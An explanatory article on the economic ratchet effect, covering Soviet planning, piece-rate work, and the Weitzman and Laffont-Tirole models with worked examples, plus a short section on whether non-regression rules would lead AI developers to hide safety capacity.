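# The ratchet effect: why agents withhold performance when good results raise future targets

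## What the ratchet effect is

The ratchet effect is the tendency of people and firms to hold back when they expect a good result today to bring a harder target tomorrow. It was a problem in Soviet planning, where a factory that met or beat its plan got a bigger plan the next year. It also occurs in piece-rate pay, sales quotas and the regulation of utilities. The name comes from the ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction.

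A factory worker who could make 100 pieces a day makes 70. The firm pays 10 cents a piece, so the worker earns $7 a day instead of $10. The worker may be lazy, but may also be trying to avoid a cut in the rate. If managers cut the rate to 7 cents when they see someone earning $10 a day, the worker will have to make 100 pieces to earn the same $7. A few weeks at $10 do not make up for that if the job lasts for years.

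Those figures are invented, but the industrial sociologist Stanley Mathewson reported a similar case in 1931. Piece workers in one of the largest American tire plants had raised their earnings to $12 a day. Management cut the rate at once, and the workers concluded that the job would never pay more than $7. One of them said they could do "much more but we are careful not to". *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) reprints that account beside one from a woman who had held many kinds of job and had learned "never to work at anything like full capacity". Such testimony is good evidence of what workers believed and why, but it doesn't measure how much output the factories lost.

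### Principal and agent

Economists call the two parties the principal and the agent. The agent does the work. The principal, who may be an employer, a planner or a regulator, sets the targets or the pay and judges the work. In the factory, the manager is the principal and the worker is the agent.

At the end of the day the manager can count 70 pieces but cannot see how hard the worker tried, which economists call hidden effort, or how fast the worker's hands are. Speed of hand is an example of the agent's type, a fixed trait that the agent knows and the principal does not. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a regulator with the same problem. The regulator sees what a project cost, but the cost depends on both the firm's inherent efficiency and its manager's effort to save money. A moderate cost may come from an efficient firm whose manager made little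 effort or from an inefficient one whose manager worked hard.

The fast worker may have a slower colleague who can make 70 pieces only by working at full effort. To keep this colleague, the firm has to pay a rate at which 70 pieces earn an acceptable day's wage. The fast worker can then earn the same $7 with less effort. The saved effort is an information rent, the surplus an agent keeps because the principal does not know the agent's type. If the manager found out, the rent would vanish, because the manager could demand 100 pieces for the same $7. As long as both workers turn in 70, the manager cannot tell them apart, and economists say that the two types pool. If the fast worker turned in 100, the types would separate, and the fast worker would lose the rent by the next revision of the rates.

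The manager could recover the missing 30 pieces through commitment, which is the principal's power to bind itself not to use what it learns against the agent later. A manager with that power could promise to leave the rate at 10 cents for two years, and a worker who believed the promise would have no reason to stop at 70.

### What the principal does and what the agent does

The ratchet effect is an agent's response to a principal who sets future targets partly from current performance. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called this way of setting targets the "ratchet principle" and described it as an almost universal feature of economic planning. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, describe how firms produce too little to avoid a demanding scheme later, because the planner revises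 the scheme in light of their results. They expected some form of the effect in any such long relationship, including taxation and delegation inside a firm.

Using past results to set future targets is reasonable in itself. When a firm installs a new machine, nobody yet knows what a fair day's output on it is, and the first months of results are the obvious guide. Bhaskar (2014), in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, uses the example of new equipment to argue that correcting the work standard as information comes in is efficient, but weakens the incentive to work hard in the meantime.

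The ratchet principle, raising targets after good performance, can occur without the ratchet effect, in which agents withhold performance because they expect higher targets. The effect can also occur without the principle. Workers who do not look ahead, or who plan to quit before the next increase, will work at full capacity for a manager who raises the quota every year. Workers who saw a piece rate cut at their last job may hold back even if their new manager would never cut one. Targets that rise with performance are therefore evidence only of the principle. To establish the effect, a researcher has to show that agents did less, or revealed less, than they could have.

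### Four conditions

The effect arises only when the agent knows something that the principal does not, performance reveals it, the relationship continues, and the principal cannot commit to ignoring what it learns. If any of these four conditions is missing, the worker in the example has little reason to stop at 70.

The private knowledge is usually the agent's type, as with the fast worker, but it can also arise later from hidden effort alone. In Bhaskar's model, neither the firm nor the worker initially knows how hard a new job is. If the worker secretly slacks, output is low and the firm concludes that the job is hard. The worker knows about the slacking, so they are more optimistic about the job than the firm and can expect an easy standard next time.

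The ratchet effect arises only if current performance helps predict future performance. If a salesperson had a high quarter because of one lucky order, the sales manager learns little about next year from it, and a sensible manager will not base much of the next quota on it. A bench worker's steady output is much better evidence of what that worker can produce in the future.

The ratchet effect requires a continuing relationship, because an agent who hides ability gives something up now and benefits only later. Charness and colleagues link this to turnover, since nobody gains by making a sacrifice to hide talent from someone they are unlikely to deal with again. Both sides must also gain more from staying together than they could get elsewhere. A fast worker who can earn $10 a day at the factory across the road has little to fear from a rate cut.

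Much of the theory depends on whether the principal can commit to future terms. Laffont and Tirole show that a regulator that can commit does best by offering the same scheme in both periods, and that ratcheting then disappears. But they assume that the regulator cannot commit, and derive from this their result that efficient firms hide their efficiency. They make this assumption because one administration cannot bind the next, and because contracts about tasks and technologies that nobody can describe yet are expensive, and sometimes impossible, to write.

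Private firms can at least sign contracts, but managers can still get around a promise about a piece rate. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) lists ways they have done so: hiring new workers for the same job at a lower rate, moving existing workers to new jobs with new rates, and reclassifying the job.

A principal can remove the ratchet effect by committing not to use the information in past results to set later targets. Committing to a known rule is not enough if the rule raises targets after good results, as it does in Weitzman's model, because the firm still has an incentive to hold back.

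### Three ways of holding back

An agent who holds back may be concealing ability, reducing effort or delaying an improvement. Each leaves different evidence, so a finding about one may have almost no bearing on the others.

Agents can conceal their ability without reducing output. Laffont and Tirole repeat a colleague's account of garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories so as not to look too productive. Detecting this requires a measure of ability that does not depend on what the agent chooses to show. Experimenters can get one in a laboratory by assigning abilities or testing them beforehand, but mostly cannot outside it. Cardella and Depew give the difficulty of observing workers' true ability as the most obvious reason why formal tests of the ratchet effect are so scarce.

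When the agent reduces effort, the count is accurate but low, because the agent makes 30 fewer pieces a day. A researcher can look for a jump in output when the threat of a rate cut goes away, or a drop when it appears. In the theory, reduced effort usually goes together with concealment, since the efficient firm hides its efficiency by working less, until its costs look like those of an inefficient one. In practice, one can occur without the other, as the Levi's case suggests.

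Delaying an improvement is harder to see than either. A worker might think of a better way to clamp the part and keep it quiet until the rate-setter has gone. Carmichael and Macleod's *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect* (2000) describes workers who respond to rate cuts by restricting output and keeping good new ideas to themselves. Regulated firms have the same motive. Cardella and Depew mention companies that may hold off on cleaner technology for fear that regulators will then require it, and monopolies that may invest less in cutting costs because a lower cost will bring a lower permitted price. In such cases performance stays flat when it would otherwise have improved, so estimating the loss requires guessing what the agent would have invented. A study that finds no drop in output is therefore weak evidence that no ideas were withheld.

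### Career concerns and other ratchets

Many people do the opposite of the worker with the 70 pieces. A new analyst stays late all through the first year because looking brilliant leads to a better job. Economists call this motive career concerns. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, distinguish career concerns from ratchet effects by what follows a good result. Career concerns are present if the result improves the agent's position in the labor market, and ratchet effects are present if it brings a tougher standard.

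Laffont and Tirole compare their agent, who may try to prove that he is inefficient, with the one in Bengt Holmström's model of careers, who tries to prove that he is efficient. They differ because in Holmström's model neither side knows at first how able the agent is, and a competitive market sets pay according to past results. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agent knows his ability from the start and has the same outside opportunities whatever the first period showed. Career concerns can also have a social cost because, as Charness and colleagues note, they can make people work too hard early on.

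Career concerns and the ratchet effect can act on the same person. A teacher whose pupils score well may get a raise, because the school takes the scores as a sign of talent. But if the school also sets next year's target from this year's scores, the teacher has a reason to want lower scores. In Kaarbøe and Olsen's model, the incentive that future pay creates for today's work is a career part minus a ratchet part, and it can be positive or negative. Which part is larger depends on how much extra pay a reputation for talent lets the agent bargain for, compared with the size of the later bonus. Rising targets may therefore be weakening a worker's incentive even when the worker is eager.

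Other fields use "ratchet" for something that goes up and does not come down. Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman found in 1961 that public spending in the United Kingdom rose that way after crises, and the historian Robert Higgs later wrote about government agencies that outlive the emergencies that led to them. The psychologist Michael Tomasello applied the word to human culture, in which each generation builds on the inventions of the last. None of these uses requires anyone to hide anything. Negotiators of an investment treaty in the 1990s used "ratchet effect" in a closer sense. They wanted a rule that would prevent a country from closing a part of its economy once it had opened it, and such a rule can give people a reason to hold back.

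### The question about AI developers

A non-regression rule lets a standard or commitment become stricter but not weaker. In environmental law, for example, InforMEA's *Non-Regression and Progression* defines it as a ban on any retreat from existing levels of protection. Even there, the rule is hard to apply because treaty clauses may not specify how to identify and measure a regression, as Mitchell and Munro find in *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections*.

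The idea is appealing for artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable models publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for and limit severe risks. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first in 2023 and 11 other companies followed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place, though it kept the protections it already had. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI developers, calls for reversing the backsliding on pause commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened key commitments.

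A law could forbid that. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to treat later loosening as dishonorable. This is the ratchet worry in a developer's own words, but it is weak evidence about what companies would do, because he is writing in hindsight and defending a change he pushed for.

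A rule against weakening safety commitments might lead AI developers to hide their safety capacity, meaning the level of protection they could achieve, whether or not they use or disclose it. It might also lead them to delay improvements they would otherwise make voluntarily. Some of the four conditions look easy to meet. A developer knows far more than a regulator about what protections it could build, and the two will deal with each other for years. It is less clear whether performance would reveal a developer's safety capacity, because a rule about written commitments might not cover what developers do in practice. A developer could then do better than it had promised without raising its own minimum.

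## Soviet planning and Weitzman's model of rising targets

Every Soviet factory worked to an annual plan that set its output, labor and supplies. Gosplan, the state planning committee at the top of the system, could not study every workshop, so planners mostly took last year's result and added something to it. This practice was known in Russian as planning "from the achieved level".

Planners raised output targets from past results, but they lowered allowances for supplies. Kushnirsky, who worked for almost 14 years at the Ukrainian branch of Gosplan's research institute before emigrating, describes this in *Soviet Planning* (1982). Gosplan approved norms for the use of materials by cutting what factories had actually used the year before. The bodies that supervised factories couldn't check the technical documents, so they had little other information to use. Factories padded their norms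 enough to meet the plan even after the cut.

The Trotskyist writer Tony Cliff, a hostile critic of the Soviet state, wrote that this way of planning put the heaviest burden on the most efficient plants. Badly run factories often got low targets. If a factory proposed a technical improvement, planners wrote the expected saving into its target. The factory kept none of the gain, and the manager was penalized if the saving failed to appear. Cliff quotes one firm's head of planning, who saw no reason to "go in for charity" and tell the higher bodies what the plant could produce.

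### How managers protected themselves

The best-known account of Soviet managers, Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), draws on published Soviet sources and on interviews from the seven months he spent among former Soviet citizens living in Germany as displaced persons. The managers the interviewees described, mostly from the 1930s and 1940s, hoarded plant capacity, workers and stocks, rushed to finish the plan in the last days of the period, and favored products that were easy to make over those that customers needed.

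A manager with hidden reserves could bargain for an easy plan and then beat it by a little. If the plan was 100 tons and the factory could make 115, reporting 102 earned the bonus without revealing the reserve.

Some of the methods involved bookkeeping. Until 1965 the main target was the gross value of output, which included unfinished goods. Kushnirsky recalls that managers understated unfinished goods in the plan and overstated them in reported results, which made the target smaller and the achievement larger. Factories also asked for more workers when planners raised an output target, often without needing them. After a 1979 decree made labor productivity a main test of performance, Kushnirsky predicted that factories would keep their approved headcount as high as possible so that they could shed a few workers each year and report steady progress.

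Berliner's witnesses had chosen not to return to the Soviet Union, many had reason to think badly of its system, and they were recalling events from years earlier. But they were describing things that they or their colleagues had done, and their accounts fit that of Kushnirsky, who worked on the planning side a generation later. Together, this is good evidence that managers hid capacity and that they expected higher targets if they did not. It doesn't show how much output the country lost or how many managers behaved this way.

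It also can't distinguish the ratchet effect from caution. Supplies were unreliable, and a manager who missed the plan drew unwelcome attention, or risked a reprimand or transfer if he missed it repeatedly. Any sensible manager would have wanted a reserve under those conditions, even if planners had promised never to raise a target.

One Soviet experiment suggests how much surplus labor a factory could hold. In 1967 the authorities let the Shchekino chemical plant keep the same total wage fund while meeting its plan with fewer people, so that those who stayed could earn more. The plant let 853 people go in less than two years, which Kushnirsky estimates at about a tenth of its workforce. In the terms of the theory, the plant shed workers once the state had committed itself not to take back the savings. The plant was a special case, though. The ministry helped to place the workers it released,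 and the authorities tried the scheme at only a few other enterprises before ending it in the early 1970s. Some of the surplus had probably built up simply because factories gained nothing by laying people off.

### The counterplan

Soviet authorities knew that factories were hiding capacity, and one of their remedies was the counterplan, in which a factory proposed to do more than the state asked. It began as a campaign in June 1930, when workers at the Karl Marx Plant in Leningrad offered to exceed their plan, and such pledges later became routine in Soviet industry. Planners eventually added financial incentives, creating what economists call the new Soviet incentive scheme.

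In the scheme Freixas and colleagues describe, the planner sets limits and three rates of pay, and the firm chooses its own target within the limits. The firm earns the most per unit for output it promises and delivers. It earns less per unit for output above the promise, and for each unit it falls short, it loses more than a promised unit would have earned.

Suppose the planner starts from 100 units and pays the manager 3 rubles for each unit promised above that. Each unit made beyond the promise earns 2 rubles, and each unit short of it costs 5. A manager who knows that the factory will make 120 units earns the most by promising exactly 120, which pays 60 rubles. Promising 110 pays 50 rubles, 30 for the promise and 20 for the surplus. Promising 130 pays 40 rubles, 90 for the promise minus 50 for the shortfall.

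If output is uncertain, the manager does best to promise an amount that the factory has a two-in-three chance of beating. (The chance of falling short should equal the gap between the first two rates divided by the gap between the penalty and the lower of those two rates, here 1/3.) The planner gets a slightly cautious forecast, early enough to look for another supplier if the factory expects to fall short.

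This result holds for a single year. Suppose the planner's starting figure for next year rises from 100 by half of whatever the manager promises above 100. A promise of 120 raises it to 110, while a promise of 110 raises it only to 105. The honest manager, who promises 120, earns 10 rubles more this year but loses 15 next year, because 5 fewer units are paid for at 3 rubles each, and loses more in later years. The counterplan therefore draws out hidden capacity only if the planner does not use the manager's promise to set the next plan.

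The economic reform of 1965 ran into similar trouble. Factories had earned large bonuses for exceeding the plan, which encouraged them to seek low targets. To reward ambitious targets, the reformers paid a higher rate for planned output than for output above the plan. According to Kushnirsky, factories then set even lower targets than before, because a high target carried a greater risk of punishment and managers could make up for the lower rate by exceeding the plan by more. The first reason is convincing, but the second doesn't add up within a single year, since a lower target earned less for any given output. The second reason makes more sense if managers also expected to be held to a high target in later years.

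### Weitzman's model

Weitzman circulated a model of the problem as an MIT working paper in 1979 and published it in 1980. In the model, the manager looks many years ahead.

In the simplest version, the manager earns a bonus *b* for each unit of output above the target and loses *b* for each unit below it. The next target equals the current one plus a fraction λ (lambda) of the overshoot. The manager discounts the future at a rate *r* per year, so a ruble next year is worth 1/(1 + *r*) rubles today.

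If the target is 100, output is 110 and λ is 0.5, the next target is 105. The rule can also lower targets, so a manager who produces only 90 gets a target of 95.

To find what an extra unit is worth, suppose that the manager makes one more unit this year and changes nothing afterwards. The bonus this year rises by *b*. Next year's target is higher by λ, which costs the manager λ*b*. That smaller overshoot then leads to a smaller increase in the target for the year after, so the target in that year is higher by only λ(1 − λ). The effect keeps shrinking by the same proportion, and the losses, discounted to today, are:

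λ*b*/(1 + *r*) + λ(1 − λ)*b*/(1 + *r*)² + λ(1 − λ)²*b*/(1 + *r*)³ + ...

Each term is the one before it multiplied by (1 − λ)/(1 + *r*). A series of that kind adds up to its first term divided by one minus the multiplier, which here comes to λ*b*/(λ + *r*). Subtracting this from the bonus gives the value of the extra unit:

*b* − λ*b*/(λ + *r*) = *rb*/(λ + *r*) = *b*/(1 + λ/*r*)

Weitzman therefore finds that the manager behaves like someone with a fixed target and a smaller effective bonus of *b*/(1 + λ/*r*).

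If λ = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1, then λ/*r* is 5 and the effective bonus is one sixth of the nominal one. With a nominal bonus of 6 rubles, an extra unit earns the manager 6 rubles this year but costs 3 rubles next year, 1.50 the year after, 75 kopecks the year after that, and so on. Those losses add up to 6 rubles, but they are worth only 5 rubles today because they come later, so the manager gains 1 ruble. The bonus works like an interest-free loan, and the manager gains only the use of the money in the meantime.

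A manager who raises output by one unit permanently faces the same incentive. The yearly bonuses fall from 6 rubles to 3, then 1.50, and so on as the target catches up. At a discount rate of 10 percent, they are worth 11 rubles today, the same as 1 ruble a year forever, starting now. Because the extra work also goes on forever, the manager will raise output only if 1 ruble a year would more than compensate for the effort.

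Only the ratio of λ to *r* matters. The table gives the effective bonus as a share of the nominal one.

| Discount rate *r* | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33% | 9% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 17% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 50% | 33% |

Even a mild ratchet greatly weakens a patient manager's incentive. When the target rises by only a tenth of the overshoot, a manager who discounts at 10 percent loses half of the incentive. The loss is much smaller for a manager who is impatient or may soon leave. If the manager in the worked example has a one-in-five chance of leaving each year, the effective bonus rises from 17 to 43 percent of the nominal one.

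The amount of output lost to the ratchet depends on how steeply the manager's cost of effort rises. Suppose that the first unit above 100 costs the manager 10 kopecks of effort, the second 20, the third 30, and so on. With a fixed target and a bonus of 6 rubles per extra unit, the manager would stop at 160 units. If the ratchet reduces the effective bonus to 1 ruble, the manager stops at 110. If the factory is already close to its physical limit and costs rise more steeply, the ratchet might reduce output by only a unit or two.

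The planner in this model can also easily fix the problem by setting the nominal bonus at 36 rubles. Its effective value is then 6, so the manager would go back to making 160 units. If the planner discounts at the same rate as the manager, this need not cost more over time. The bonuses for a permanent extra unit are worth as much today as 6 rubles a year forever, although the planner pays most of them early. A planner could hardly do this without knowing how patient each manager was, and managers would have to believe that the rule would stay in place after they had collected their large first payments.

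In the model, a factory can also beat its target every year when its manager hides nothing. If output grows by a steady amount each year, the overshoot settles at that amount divided by λ. A factory that grows by 2 units a year under a λ of 0.5 ends up beating its target by 4 units every year. A long record of slightly overfulfilled plans, often taken as a sign of concealment, is therefore weak evidence that managers were holding back.

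### What chance adds

In Weitzman's model, the manager does not know what conditions later years will bring. In the simple version above, this uncertainty makes surprisingly little difference to the incentive, because an extra unit today raises later targets by λ, λ(1 − λ) and so on, whatever happens to output in those years. The manager can ignore forecasts and, given this year's conditions, produce until the effort of making one more unit just offsets the effective bonus. Output rises in good years and falls in bad ones, but the effective bonus stays the same.

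The rule also makes no distinction between luck and effort. If a mild winter adds 10 units to output, the manager in the example collects an extra 60 rubles now and later loses bonuses with a present value of 50 rubles.

These results assume a manager who does not mind risk and a bonus that changes at the same rate above and below the target. Under the Soviet system, however, managers lost far more by narrowly missing the plan than they gained by narrowly beating it. In the simple model, a manager who has already made an extra unit gains 1 ruble by reporting it now and, at a discount rate of 10 percent, about 91 kopecks by saving it for next year, so there is no reason to hide it. Hiding finished goods makes sense when the manager fears a bad year in which a few units will decide whether the factory meets its plan. Some of the hoarding that Berliner's witnesses described was probably insurance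 of this kind, while the ratchet gave managers a reason not to make the extra goods in the first place.

### A planner who follows a rule

Critics of the model mainly object to its planner, who applies the same λ every year without considering why a factory did well. If a factory's output jumps from 100 units to 160, Weitzman's planner next asks for 130, whereas another planner might conclude that the factory had low costs and demand 160 from then on. Freixas and colleagues object that the model takes the scheme as given, though it need not be the best one available, and that the planner has committed to it in advance. Laffont and Tirole likewise place the paper among studies of "nonoptimal mechanisms", meaning schemes that a principal would not choose after working out the best response to the agent.

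Weitzman's model includes the harm from revising targets but leaves out the benefit. In the simple version, a planner who can commit has no reason to choose a λ above zero, since the ratchet only weakens the bonus. Real planners raised targets because past results were informative. Freixas and colleagues cite a 1979 result by Holmström, who found that under the new Soviet incentive scheme, revising targets generally works better than fixing them, despite the ratchet effect.

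But a planner with too many factories to understand may well follow a fixed rule. Gosplan drew up about 2,000 material balances for the 1981 plan, each matching supply and demand for a product, and Kushnirsky puts the number drawn up by the ministries at 25,000. Gosplan set its norms for materials by subtracting a compulsory cut from last year's use, which is the kind of rule Weitzman assumed. Freixas and colleagues partly concede this point. One reason they give for planners not committing to a schedule of future incentives is the expense of designing one for many enterprises.

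The assumption that the rule stays the same is harder to defend. Soviet authorities rewrote the bonus system in 1965, made labor productivity a compulsory target again in 1973, and changed the main indicators in 1979. Kushnirsky adds that the rates at which factories could pay into their bonus funds varied a good deal over time, and between factories in the same industry. A manager could not have counted on any particular *b* or λ for decades. With λ at 0.5 this is a small problem, because about 90 percent of the loss from an extra unit falls within three years. With λ at 0.1, less than half of the loss falls within three years, so the formula requires the manager to trust the rule for much longer.

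Planners also tried to learn what factories could do. In the late 1960s Gosplan began a search for "intensive" targets, meaning targets that would use a factory's real capacity, and gave most of the work to Kushnirsky's institute. Inspection teams visited representative factories, while researchers looked for a single index of how demanding a plan was. One proposal multiplied labor productivity by the share of capacity in use, and another took the square root of their sum. Under the official instructions of 1980, after more than ten years of work, supervisors were to choose one or two of the old indicators according to the industry. Kushnirsky thought the inspections had gone better than the index, but that all the attempts to find the factories' real capacity had failed. Planners still had the previous year's results, which came from the factories.

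## Laffont and Tirole: why efficient firms hide their efficiency

Weitzman's planner applies the same rule every year, whatever the results suggest about the factory. Freixas and colleagues studied a planner who sets new terms each year based on last year's output and cannot promise to do otherwise. A firm that knows this has to decide whether to reveal its efficiency through its output.

### Two types of firm

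In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. In each of two years, the planner offers a linear scheme, with a fixed sum (which can be a charge) plus a bonus for every unit, and the firm chooses how much to make. The planner wants output but also wants to pay as little as possible, because raising a ruble costs society more than a ruble.

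Suppose that a unit of output is worth 15 rubles to society and that raising a ruble costs society 1.50. The planner should then pay up to 10 rubles for a unit. Making *y* units costs the inefficient firm *y*²/2 rubles and the efficient firm *y*²/4. At a bonus of 9 rubles per unit, the inefficient firm earns the most by making 9 units and the efficient firm by making 18.

A planner who knew the firm's type would pay a bonus of 10 rubles and take the whole profit through the fixed charge. A planner who thinks the two types equally likely can't do this, because a charge that took all of an efficient firm's profit would drive an inefficient firm out. With only one year, the best linear scheme has a bonus of 9 rubles and a charge of 40.50. The inefficient firm breaks even, and the efficient firm keeps 40.50 rubles as its information rent. The planner sets the bonus below 10 to reduce this rent,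 although doing so also lowers output.

When there is a second year and the efficient firm makes 18 units in the first, the planner recognizes it as efficient and takes all of its profit in the second. If it makes 9 units, as an inefficient firm would, it earns 20.25 rubles less in the first year. But the planner learns nothing and offers the same terms again, which are worth another 40.50 rubles to the firm. The efficient firm therefore hides its efficiency whenever a ruble next year is worth more than 50 kopecks to it today.

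If a ruble next year is worth less than about 40 kopecks today, the efficient firm always makes 18 units. Between 40 and 50 kopecks, it sometimes makes 18 units and sometimes 9, which economists call a semi-separating outcome. If it always made 18, the planner would take an output of 9 as proof of inefficiency and offer generous terms the next year. Those terms would be worth 50 rubles to an efficient firm, enough to make hiding its efficiency profitable. Bisceglia and Piccolo (2025), in *On the Ratchet Effect with Product Market Competition*, also find semi-separating outcomes among competing firms. Some principals in their model learn their agents' types early, but total output need not rise over time.

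The planner can get the efficient firm to reveal itself by raising the first-year bonus, since a firm that hides then gives up more. If the firm values a ruble next year at 90 kopecks today, the bonus has to be about 13.42 rubles, for output worth only 10. Freixas and colleagues prove that if a higher bonus always makes hiding cost the firm more, the best first-year bonus is at least as high as the best bonus in a one-year relationship. The planner may also set first-year terms that an inefficient firm will refuse, so that an efficient firm can hide only by producing nothing. This can be worthwhile even if the planner would want both types to operate in a one-year relationship.

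### The regulator and the project

In this two-type model, an efficient firm can lie only by pretending to be the other type, which may be much less efficient. Laffont and Tirole let efficiency take any value within a range, so the firm can understate its efficiency by as little as it likes.

In their model, a regulator needs a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The cost of the project is

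*c* = β − *e*

where β (beta) is the firm's type, meaning what the project would cost if the manager made no effort, and *e* is the saving that the manager's effort brings. A high β means an inefficient firm. The regulator sees only *c*. It reimburses that cost and adds a transfer *s*, which depends on *c*. The manager's payoff is *s* − ψ(*e*), where ψ (psi) is the burden of effort, which grows faster the harder the manager is already working. After the first period the regulator writes a new contract, and the firm can leave at any time and earn nothing.

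For example, let ψ(*e*) = *e*²/2 and let β be uniformly distributed between 10 and 10.6, with all amounts in millions of dollars. At an effort of 1, the manager's disutility from saving one more dollar is exactly one dollar, so an effort of 1 is efficient for every type. A regulator who knew β would set a cost target of β − 1 and pay a transfer of 0.5, which would just cover the effort and leave the firm no rent.

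A regulator who does not know β and deals with the firm only once could offer a fixed-price contract, which pays the firm a set sum and lets it keep whatever it saves. To keep the least efficient firm, the regulator must set the price at 10.1, which covers that firm's cost of 9.6 and its effort of 0.5. Every firm then makes the efficient effort, but the most efficient one has a cost of only 9, plus 0.5 for effort, so it earns a rent of 0.6, or $600,000.

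The regulator can reduce this rent by asking inefficient firms for less effort. An efficient firm earns its rent by matching a weaker firm's cost with less effort, and the effort it saves is worth more when the weaker firm works harder. If raising a dollar costs society $1.50, the best one-period scheme sets effort at 1 − (β − 10)/3, which is 1 for the most efficient firm and 0.8 for the least efficient. This lowers the most efficient firm's rent from $600,000 to $540,000. Each type has a different cost under this scheme, from 9 to 9.8, so the regulator can work out the firm's type from its accounts.

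### What a regulator with commitment would do

A regulator that could commit would offer this one-period scheme twice. Laffont and Tirole give the argument in an early version of their paper. Any two-period contract gives a firm one pair of cost and transfer in the first period and another in the second. A one-period contract could choose between the same two pairs by lottery, with odds set by the discount factor δ (delta), which is what a dollar next period is worth today. If δ is 0.9, the lottery picks the first pair with a probability of 1/1.9, or about 53 percent.

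Both sides value the lottery exactly as they value the two-period contract, apart from scale. But a contract that gave the firm the average of the two pairs for certain would be better, because each additional unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. Varying the terms between periods therefore gains nothing, and the best constant terms are those of the one-period scheme.

The most efficient firm then earns a rent of $540,000 in each period. After the first period, the regulator knows exactly which firm it is dealing with but keeps paying the rent, although it would prefer to demand an effort of 1 and cut the transfer until the rent was gone. A regulator without commitment will do that, so in the first period the firm has to consider what the regulator will learn from its accounts.

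### Why a small lie pays

Suppose the regulator offers the fixed-price contract in the first period and then accepts the β implied by the firm's accounts. A firm with a β of 10 should make an effort of 1 and report a cost of 9. It can instead pose as a firm with a β of 10.1 by reporting 9.1.

Its cost is 0.1 higher, so it keeps 0.1 less of the fixed price. But its effort falls from 1 to 0.9, which reduces the burden of effort by 0.095, from 0.5 to 0.405. The lie therefore costs the firm 0.005, or $5,000, in the first period.

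In the second period, the regulator sets a cost target of 9.1 and a transfer of 0.5, the terms for a firm with a β of 10.1. The firm again meets the target with an effort of 0.9 and keeps 0.095, or $95,000. With δ at 0.9, that is worth $85,500 today, about 17 times what the lie cost.

A smaller lie brings a larger net gain for its size. A firm that overstates its type by 0.01 loses $50 now and gains $9,950 next period, before discounting. In general, a lie of size *x* costs *x*²/2 in the first period and gains *x* − *x*²/2 in the second. The loss is second-order, meaning it shrinks with the square of the lie, because slightly reducing effort from its best level barely changes profit. The gain is first-order, meaning it shrinks only in proportion to the lie.

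The fixed-price contract is only one possible scheme, and the regulator might try others. Laffont and Tirole prove that none of them separates all types. Assume for the sake of argument that some scheme does, so that each type *x* chooses its own cost *c*(*x*) and receives a transfer *s*(*x*). Let *U*(*x*) be the first-period payoff to a firm of type β if it produces at the cost meant for type *x*:

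*U*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) − ψ(β − *c*(*x*))

A firm that honestly chooses *x* = β earns nothing in the second period, because the regulator then knows its type and takes the whole rent. The firm will therefore be honest only if doing so earns it at least as much over the two periods as choosing *x* slightly above or slightly below β.

If the firm poses as less efficient by a small amount ε (epsilon), it will earn a rent of about ε next period, worth δε today. It will refrain only if *U* falls by at least δε, so the slope of *U* at β must be −δ or lower.

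If the firm poses as slightly more efficient, the regulator will set next period's target too high for it. The firm can then quit and earn nothing, just as it would have earned nothing by being honest. Since the lie doesn't reduce its later earnings, the firm will be honest only if lying would lose it money now. The slope of *U* at β must therefore be zero or higher.

The slope of *U* cannot be both at or below −δ and at or above zero, so the scheme cannot exist. Laffont and Tirole show that *U* has a slope almost everywhere because, in any separating scheme, a less efficient firm must have a higher cost and a lower transfer, and functions that move in only one direction have a slope almost everywhere. The result therefore holds over every stretch of the range, however short.

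### Taking the money and leaving

The regulator could try to get the efficient firm to report honestly by paying it now for the rent it will lose later. In the example, the firm with a β of 10 gains $85,500 by lying and loses $5,000, so an extra payment of $80,500 for reporting a cost of 9 would just offset the net gain.

But a firm with a β of 10.1 can also report a cost of 9 by raising its effort from 1 to 1.1. The extra effort costs it $5,000 more than it saves, but the regulator then pays it $80,500. Next period the regulator demands a cost of 9 for a transfer that does not cover the firm's effort, so the firm leaves, $75,500 better off. Bhaskar calls this strategy "take the money and run".

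To keep the two firms apart, the regulator has to make the lower cost much harder to reach. If these were the only two types, their costs would have to differ by at least $855,000, compared with $100,000 under full information. If the efficient firm kept its cost of 9, the other would have to report at least 9.855, which means an effort of only 0.245. The regulator would pay the less efficient firm for very little effort so that the efficient firm would be willing to reveal its efficiency.

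### One target for everyone

If the regulator's uncertainty is small, separating firms is not worth the loss it causes. Suppose β lies between 10 and 10.1 and the regulator sets a single target of 9.1 with a transfer of 0.5. The least efficient firm makes an effort of 1, while the most efficient makes 0.9 and keeps a rent of $95,000. As the range narrows, the rent and the lost effort shrink toward zero. The loss from separating firms does not shrink, because separation requires their costs to be far apart even when the firms are similar.

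Laffont and Tirole show that when the range of possible efficiency levels is narrow enough, any scheme that does better for the regulator than the best single target still involves a great deal of pooling. Either almost all firms produce at the same cost, or the preferred cost switches back and forth infinitely many times along the range. Even in the second case, some firms from nearly opposite ends of the range produce at the same cost. They could not prove that a single target is always best.

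In the wider range from 10 to 10.6, the best single target is 9.4, with a transfer of 0.72. The most efficient firm then makes an effort of 0.6 and the least efficient 1.2, more than it would make if the regulator knew its type. The average effort is 0.9, the same as under commitment. Laffont and Tirole show that this equality holds whenever types are evenly spread and the burden of effort is quadratic, as here. The ratchet effect shifts effort from more efficient firms to less efficient ones, so it would not show up in average costs.

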